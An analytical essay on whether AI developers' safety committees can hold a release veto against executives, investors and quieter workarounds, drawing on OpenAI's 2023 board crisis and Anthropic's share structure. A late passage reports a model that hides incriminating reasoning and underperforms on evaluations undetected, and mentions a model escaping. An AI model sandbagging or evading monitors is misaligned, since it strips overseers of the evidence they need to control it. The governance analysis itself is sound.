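The ratings depend on what companies have written down, so a developer with an active committee that it left out of its framework would score badly. A developer can also score too well, because a committee can count as oversight even if it has no veto. The number of committees should rise soon, because the six companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to set up independent board committees. Unless they also give those committees a veto, OpenAI's will remain the only one of the six known to be able to halt a release.

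## How a veto holds up against chief executives and investors

Management accepted both of the formal delays that OpenAI's committee is known to have requested. A refusal that management badly wanted to reverse would be harder to sustain. Even if nobody can lawfully ignore a refusal, it lasts only as long as the people who support it stay in their posts, and a chief executive who cannot overrule them may be able to replace them or wait for them to leave.

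A committee's refusal to allow a model's release is secure only if the company would lose more by replacing the committee than it would gain by releasing the model now instead of waiting for approval. The losses include legal fees, lost time, resignations and damage to the company's reputation. Management can replace the members with little loss by waiting for their terms to end, but this helps only if the terms end before the committee would have agreed anyway.

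### Pricing a six-week delay

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a risk committee there vetoed a model that would have raised sales by a tenth, and the veto delayed its release by six weeks. The company would lose about $780 million in revenue. If management could replace the committee in two weeks, it would recover the other four weeks' sales, or about $520 million. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 11%, the profit on those sales would be about $57 million, though the margin could be much higher if the new model ran on computers that Anthropic had already paid for.

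Legal fees would probably be less than that, so most of C has to come from how other people react. Staff might resign, customers might leave, and a regulator might open an investigation. The share price could matter more than any of these. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November, so a 1% fall would be a loss of $15 billion. But investors might instead welcome the removal of directors who were holding back a product, and then the rise in the share price would add to G instead of C.

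A committee can also reduce G, management's gain from fighting a veto, by naming the missing safeguard and promising to approve the model once staff have put it in place, rather than issuing an open-ended refusal.

### Five days in November 2023

The main test of this condition came at OpenAI in November 2023, although the board was dismissing a chief executive rather than refusing a release. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president the same day.

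Fan and Nguyen describe what followed. By Saturday, news outlets were reporting that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had filled in for two days. On Monday Microsoft announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signers wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

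Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and press reports said the sale was in doubt without Altman. By Wednesday, Altman and Brockman were back in their jobs. The new board had three members, of whom only Adam D'Angelo had served on the old board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

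Nobody had the legal power to remove the four OpenAI directors who fired Sam Altman in November 2023. They gave way because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff. The people who wanted Altman back had to endure five days of disruption to reverse the board's decision.

### Was the power worthless, or did the board use it badly?

Several of the people involved testified about these events in Musk v. Altman. The trial began in April 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The testimony supports two quite different conclusions.

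A board's formal power may be worthless once investors and employees unite against it. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft could also hire OpenAI's employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk, Courthouse News reported. Microsoft would not have withdrawn that offer even if the board had explained itself better.

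The offer put pressure even on employees who cared mainly about safety. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed the letter only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. The letter is therefore weak evidence that 670 people thought the board was wrong about Altman.

The alternative explanation is that this board failed because it explained itself badly, had not prepared, and fired Altman, a much blunter measure than a veto. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers from the directors. Altman testified that they gave him little justification beyond saying that he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). Microsoft and Altman were both defendants, so they had reason to make the board look bad, but the board's public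 statements at the time were hardly more informative.

The directors had more to say. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He testified that he had gathered evidence of deception. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that Helen Toner, another of the four, attributed the decision to a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" rather than to any single act. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). If employees had read all this on the Friday, they might still have signed the letter, but probably in smaller numbers.

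The board had also not secured the support of its own allies. According to Brockman, Murati was the only senior manager who knew about the dismissal in advance. Within three days, both Murati, the board's first interim chief executive, and Sutskever, the director whose concerns had started the process, had signed the employees' letter.

The second explanation is more convincing for the refusals a safety committee would normally make. When a board dismisses a popular chief executive, staff have a leader to follow to another company. If a committee holds back one model for six weeks, the chief executive is still there and nobody's shares become worthless. OpenAI's two later delays fit this view, though two uncontested cases are weak evidence. The pessimist is probably right about larger refusals. If a committee blocked a company's main model for a year and staff expected to lose most of their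 savings, even a careful explanation might not keep them.

### What executives control

A chief executive usually controls most of what directors know. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because the board was used to being poorly informed. A director who learns of a product after its release cannot veto that release. She would also struggle to justify a veto to investors, who could ask the chief executive for details she did not have.

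Executives can influence board appointments even when someone else formally makes them. In 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both OpenAI's nonprofit board and its company board. Not For Private Gain notes that each runs a business that is a large enough OpenAI customer to be profiled on OpenAI's website. A director whose company depends on OpenAI's products has a reason to avoid a feud with its management, though that does not make either of them Altman's ally. Chief executives can also benefit from empty seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that under the charter Anthropic had in early October 2026, the chief executive could break a tie on the board.

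Pay affects the staff a committee relies on as well as its members. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements said departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares this way, and the company dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. Under those terms, an engineer with most of their savings in OpenAI shares would have had reason to hesitate before resigning in public support of a committee's veto.

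### What investors control

Investors rarely need a vote to put pressure on a company that must keep raising money. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit structure within two years. A 2025 round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

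OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit kept formal control and its safety committee, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company removed the cap on investors' profits. These investors evidently cared more about their returns than about the committee's power to delay a product. They might care more about that power if a veto proved expensive.

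A developer could use the same kind of contract to protect a veto. Each funding agreement could state that a veto does not entitle the investor to withdraw, and that any attempt to weaken the committee releases the developer from some obligation to that investor. A developer with several eager investors could probably get these terms, but one running out of money would have much less bargaining power.

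The companies that invest in AI developers often also supply their computing power. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as its chips reached certain delivery and deployment milestones. AMD paid half of that when Anthropic went public. A committee that halted a large training run could in principle slow the deployment of new chips and so delay the rest of the investment. Anthropic can also still request up to $10 billion in financing from Google, subject to conditions. Zinner stresses that these contracts aren't evidence that any supplier has used its rights to pressure the company.

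Anthropic is well placed to resist such pressure for now. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But it expects to keep about $117 billion from the share offering and the accompanying private stock sale, enough to meet those commitments without new investors. Its total commitments are roughly $900 billion, so this protection will not last indefinitely.

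Investors can also use lawsuits to put pressure on a board. During the November 2023 crisis, Reuters reported that some OpenAI investors were considering suing the board, although they would have struggled to show that a nonprofit's directors owed them a profit. Even a weak suit can frighten part-time directors if they have to pay their own lawyers. The case brought by Musk, an early donor, shows that funders do not always sue to speed up development.

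### Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a structure that separates ownership from control. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the offering, describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the votes work.

| Holder | What it votes on | What it could do about a refusal |
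|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors | Replace most of the board, but not decide on a release itself |
| Company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | Keep three allies on the board and decide most shareholder votes |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% | Very little while the founders agree |
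| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Use their contracts, but not their shares |
| Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Possibly help the founders overrule the trust |

Anthropic's board is not known to have given a committee of trust-elected directors a veto over releases, but if it did, investors could not vote out those directors or any others. According to the filing, public shareholders generally cannot affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company and have no say in electing directors. Selling more stock would not dilute the founders' 50.1%, so an investor could not gain control by buying shares. Investors could still sell their stock or refuse to buy more.

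The founders are in a much stronger position. Before the offering, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei both sat on the board, which Daniela Amodei chairs. The three directors whom the founders elect could dissolve the committee if just one of the trust's four directors joined them. In early October one of the trust's board seats was vacant, so its directors lacked a majority even if they all agreed, and the chief executive could break a tie. Anthropic has since adopted a new charter, which may have changed the tie-breaking rule.

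Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could respond by replacing the directors it chose. Its trustees choose their own successors, so a chief executive cannot simply dismiss them, which gives a refusal some protection. But under the S-1, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026), so it could act only through the slow process of choosing directors. The trust's original design gave it advance notice of certain important board decisions (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023), but notice is much weaker than a power to stop them.

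Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the last protection against the founders depends on the employees, and OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check every way of changing or ending the trust.

According to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can direct their company's vote. If no majority agrees, the special share follows the split among ordinary shareholders, which would give the public some influence. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days.

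The founders have some reasons to respect a veto. They created the trust and gave it most of the board seats, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. But each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Mowshowitz also writes that the filing presents slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. A committee at Anthropic would be well protected from impatient shareholders, but it would depend heavily on the founders' goodwill.

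OpenAI's nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This would protect a veto from both investors and executives if the nonprofit's board and the company's board did not share so many members. The nonprofit would also have to keep these powers after the share offering that OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

### Making the committee expensive to replace

Fixed terms stop management from replacing a committee the week after a refusal. On a committee of three with staggered three-year terms, one seat comes up each year. If all three members refuse a release, management must wait one to two years to replace a majority. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms with no term limit. If terms are renewable, a member who wants to stay may avoid upsetting whoever decides on reappointment. A single longer term would solve this, but the committee would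 lose experienced members.

The company should allow removal of committee members only for serious misconduct, because a fixed term offers little protection if somebody can end it early. Bank rules protect some chief risk officers in a similar way, and a company's certificate of incorporation can do the same for directors. The company should also fix the committee's size so that the board cannot pack it with friendly members. None of this stops members from resigning under pressure, as OpenAI's directors in effect did. Indemnities and insurance that the company cannot cancel would at least protect the savings of members threatened with lawsuits.

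If outsiders appoint the committee's members, a chief executive can't pick replacements, but the outsiders also have to care about safety. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They may well choose sensible directors, but a committee facing an angry chief executive would want support from someone who could understand the technical reasons for its refusal.

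The committee also needs its own staff and lawyers, with a budget set several years in advance so that management cannot cut it after a veto. In 2023, such staff and lawyers could have helped OpenAI's directors prepare a fuller public explanation, brief Microsoft and find an interim chief executive who would keep supporting them. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit board has separate counsel. Lawyers who also advise management would have a conflict of interest when the committee and management disagreed.

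Publishing refusals would make it harder to replace the committee quietly. A company could publish each refusal after 30 days, leaving out details that would help attackers, or immediately if anyone removed a committee member before then. At a listed company, publishing a refusal could move the share price, so members might hesitate to refuse a release, and management might fight harder to prevent a refusal. The company also has to publish the committee's reasons. OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal immediately but gave very little explanation, and the publicity mostly helped the people trying to reverse the decision.

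## How a veto can be avoided without being overruled

Replacing a committee after a refusal is slow and attracts attention. Managers can often get what they want more quietly if the committee never has the chance to refuse or never sees a reason to. The veto stays in the company's documents. Some managers arrange this deliberately, but busy people can cause it just as easily by sincerely believing that a rule doesn't apply to their project.

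### Deciding that a model needs no approval

Before the SSC existed, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, months before GPT-4's release.

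Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After investigating further, it confirmed that the tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand, but said the board approved them later. Late approval is a much weaker check than it sounds, because members of the public had already used the model, and refusing would have meant accusing one of the board's own parent companies of a breach.

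Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that nobody told OpenAI's directors about the tests, and that one of them found out from an employee. Hagey also describes a board meeting that winter at which Altman said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

In 2023, a dispute arose at OpenAI over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, needed the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that the legal department had said it didn't. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Hagey's account does not establish whether Altman misled Murati or misunderstood the lawyer. OpenAI generally answers questions about this period by saying that the law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in 2024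 that the old board had not dismissed Altman over product safety, but that doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval.

An exemption may have been reasonable, since a cheaper version of an approved model is often no more dangerous than the original. But the person who reported that the release was exempt also wanted it to go ahead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group now decides whether a doubtful case counts as a covered model. This is an improvement, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints that group.

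A company can avoid most of these arguments by basing the veto on what happens, whatever the company calls it. The committee's approval could be required whenever a new or retrained model's output will reach people outside the company, including in a launch, a preview, an experiment or a test in one country. Only the committee could grant an exemption, and it would do so in writing. Toner could also have answered her question quickly if every director had access to a register of approvals.

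### Changing the rule before applying it

Management can also keep the approval step but change the standards the committee applies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows such a change in response to a rival, though under narrower conditions than critics sometimes suggest. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

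Those conditions do limit OpenAI, but they would still let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be the more protective of the two, although seven times as many attempts would get through. It could argue that determined attackers would use the rival's model anyway. That argument is sometimes right for misuse, but it is much weaker for accidents, because a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break into somebody's servers. The clause doesn't distinguish between misuse and accidents.

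The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's weak safeguards could also influence an ordinary decision without triggering the public acknowledgement. The committee should have to consent to either kind of adjustment.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a document, the Frontier Governance Framework, instead of editing the Preparedness Framework. The new framework's top tier for cyberattacks uses almost exactly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but it omits the instruction to halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain lists other losses. For example, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outside testers on some high-risk models when good testing is available, while under the new framework it "may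 solicit" outside input.

OpenAI anticipated this criticism when it published the new document, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers some risks, such as the manipulation of public opinion, that the Preparedness Framework leaves to other policies. But the new document is the one California can enforce, and OpenAI's legal department, not the SSC, decides which changes to it are necessary.

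A rule can also be missing when the company needs it. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI still had no standard for safeguards at that level when Astra arrived.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and listed new security controls |
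| 18 August | Said it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient under the existing framework |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". OpenAI's position is reasonable up to a point. It describes the framework as a guide for spotting new capabilities and then planning how to handle them, and says it handled its first models with dangerous biological abilities the same way. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the rewrite as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the break-in. The controls OpenAI adopted for Astra may also have been better than any it could have written in 2025, before it had such a model to test.

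The people who decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough also decided what "good enough" meant in the same few weeks. A committee reviewing the release would have had no earlier standard to hold them to. By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework, and the April 2025 version was nearly 20 months old. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year.

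The committee should have to approve any change to a threshold, a safeguard standard or the definition of a covered model. A change that weakens a rule should apply only to models whose training starts afterwards, so that nobody can relax a rule for a model that has just failed to meet it. If no standard exists, the company should write one and get the committee's approval before it continues. An urgent change that makes a rule stricter could take effect at once.

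### Leaving too little time to find anything

*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a major model before its launch. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. The Washington Post had published a similar account of GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The Post's sources said the company squeezed the main safety tests into about a week and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

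OpenAI's best defence of shorter testing is automation. It wrote in the Preparedness Framework that it needs tests that can keep up with more frequent model releases, backed by occasional slower investigations. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may well have covered more than a month did in 2023.

Some problems take time to find. Suppose each day of expert testing has a 10% chance of exposing a particular flaw. A one-week test would miss it 48% of the time, and a six-week test about 1% of the time. A committee that saw the one-week results would get a clean report if the flaw was absent, but also nearly half the time if it was present.

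Astra shows how the pressure can return at the end of a fairly careful process. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks. But on 1 September it wrote that it was still running a new wave of simulated attacks on the model's safeguards, and it released the model two days later. If the SSC waited for those results, it had at most two days to read them. It may have seen results from earlier rounds, and the last round may have been only a final check.

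Starting the review period only on full disclosure, as with the deadline for required approval, would deal with part of this. The file should contain results for the version that the company will release, because later training can change a model's behaviour. Each important late result should extend the review by a few days. The company should not announce a launch date until the committee has voted, because a public date makes each extra day of testing look like a failure.

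### The people who produce the evidence

A committee with plenty of time can still have poor evidence. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web repeated the story in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and conceded that it should have asked for comment first.

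The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI's spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides mostly agree that the work is now done by senior staff in separate subject areas, but disagree about whether that still amounts to a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

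The new arrangement may be better in some ways. Specialists who sit near the engineers can spot problems earlier, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. OpenAI also slowed Astra down only about a week after the reported change, so the reorganisation had not disabled the whole process. But a committee loses a group whose main job is to consider all the risks together. Someone who saw a model's middling scores in hacking, deception and long-term planning might worry about the combination, while people who saw only one of those scores would not.

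A board shouldn't manage the organisation chart, but it could reasonably require the company to get the committee's approval before closing, merging or moving the function that tests models for the committee. It could also ask for a short list of which tests would stop and who would be responsible for the rest. One named person should still present the combined results and have the same protection from dismissal as the senior safety officer.

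The dispute over individual staff is more bitter. On about 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Koch et al., who help AI whistleblowers, complain that the company repeated this charge without further evidence.

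The researchers answered the following week in a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council, so the letter was not the reason OpenAI fired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when the company was still working out its policies. Balesni had been trying to get several developers to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable, and says he did so in discussion with directors and senior executives. Because of an IT failure, Wang still had access to an executive's inbox, where she accidentally opened a sensitive email. She says she reported it within minutes. All three deny being the source of a press leak about new model designs.

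Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has good reasons to guard secrets that would help attackers or rivals, and it may hold evidence that it cannot publish. The researchers' account also fits an honest disagreement over rules that nobody had written down clearly. For a committee, the effect on everyone else may matter more than the merits of the three cases. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and an engineer who is unsure what counts as a firing offence will probably tell the committee less.

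They also asked OpenAI in their letter not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with outside assessors. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it brought in METR and three other organisations, with written protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. The protocols address some of the concerns in the letter, but they came too late for the people who had needed such rules in the summer.

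The committee should be told of any plan to dismiss someone who produces safety evidence for it, and have a few days to talk to that person without management present. It shouldn't be able to protect an employee who really has leaked secrets. Its own lawyer could review the evidence in confidence and tell the members whether it supports the stated reason for dismissal, which the public has not been able to check.

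A company's design choices can also weaken the evidence available to the committee. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose in evaluations, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that a technique which made Astra smarter and cheaper to run also made it harder to monitor. If that is true, the company gave up some of the committee's evidence for a better product, and the committee should have had a vote on that decision. The committee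 could set a minimum detection rate for the monitors and require its approval before the company scales up a design that falls below that rate.

### Moving the work somewhere else

If a veto covers only public releases, management can get much of a model's value by using it internally. A safeguard can also miss internal work when nobody is trying to avoid it. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was outside that group because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated its capabilities. A committee whose powers began only when management rated a model as dangerous would have missed it for the same reason.

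OpenAI has since added a check at this point. Staff could not use Astra internally until it had been through what OpenAI calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation. This is close to requiring approval, but it is unclear who decides whether a model has passed or who can waive the test. A committee could strengthen the check by setting the pass mark itself and allowing no one else to waive the test.

A developer's partner can also bypass a veto, as Microsoft's tests in India showed. Once a partner has its own copy of a model, the developer's internal rules have little effect unless a contract extends them to the partner. The developer should therefore share the parameters only if the partner agrees to get the same approvals for the same uses, keep logs that the committee can read, and lose access if it skips a step. A partner as large as Microsoft might refuse these terms, especially if it also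 supplies the computing power.

No developer is publicly known to have used a subsidiary to bypass a safety committee, but the opportunity exists. The SSC's oversight extends to affiliates that OpenAI controls, so it might not cover a joint venture in which OpenAI held 40% and someone else made the decisions. Applying the veto to the model, including any copy or retrained version, no matter who holds it would close most of this gap. The transfer itself should also require the committee's approval, because the committee may have no authority over the new holder afterwards.

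### Warning signs and remedies

Directors are more likely to notice a small oddity, such as a missing register entry or a framework that changes in the month of a launch, than to hear someone say they intend to avoid a review. None of the signs in the table proves bad faith, but each is a good reason to ask for the records.

| Route | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring approval unnecessary | A model is in use with no entry in the register | Functional definition of a release; only the committee grants exemptions |
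| Weakening the rule | A framework changes shortly before a launch | Committee consent; weaker rules apply only to later models |
| Leaving the rule unwritten | A model nears a threshold that has no safeguard standard | Development waits until the committee approves a standard |
| Shortening the review | The launch date comes before the test results | Clock starts on full disclosure of results for the final version |
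| Splitting up the testers | Nobody can present all the results together | Committee consent to reorganisation; one named presenter |
| Dismissing or frightening staff | Internal reports of problems suddenly fall | Notice to the committee and a private interview before dismissal |
| Building a less readable model | Monitors catch less in deliberate tests | Minimum detection rate before scaling up |
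| Moving work inside or to a partner | Heavy use of an unreleased model; copies leave the company | Veto follows the model and all its copies |

These remedies have a drawback, because a committee that had to consent to every edit of every testing procedure would soon be doing management's job badly. To avoid this, it could approve categories of routine change in advance and have the safety officer report those changes each month.

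### Routes that drafting cannot close

A clause requiring full disclosure covers only what the company knows, so it cannot make people report a danger that nobody has recognised. In July, OpenAI's managers did not know what the agents' message board meant.

A contract also cannot make employees candid. The committee can insist on private interviews, but an engineer who hopes for a promotion, or who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs, may still say that everything is fine. If the committee hears of unusually few problems in a month, it cannot tell from the minutes whether the models are behaving well or people have stopped reporting problems.

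A committee's veto does not bind researchers who leave the company. If the committee refuses a training method, researchers who believe in it can join a rival or found a company and try it there. Contracts can protect some trade secrets but not a general idea of what works, and California largely bans agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Only a law that also covered the new employer could restrict the experiment there.

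The hardest case is a committee whose members would rather not know about the risks. They could have every power in the table and still leave the register unopened, accept a two-day review because the launch is important, or grant every exemption management requests. A rule can make them vote and sign their names, but it can't make them want to investigate.
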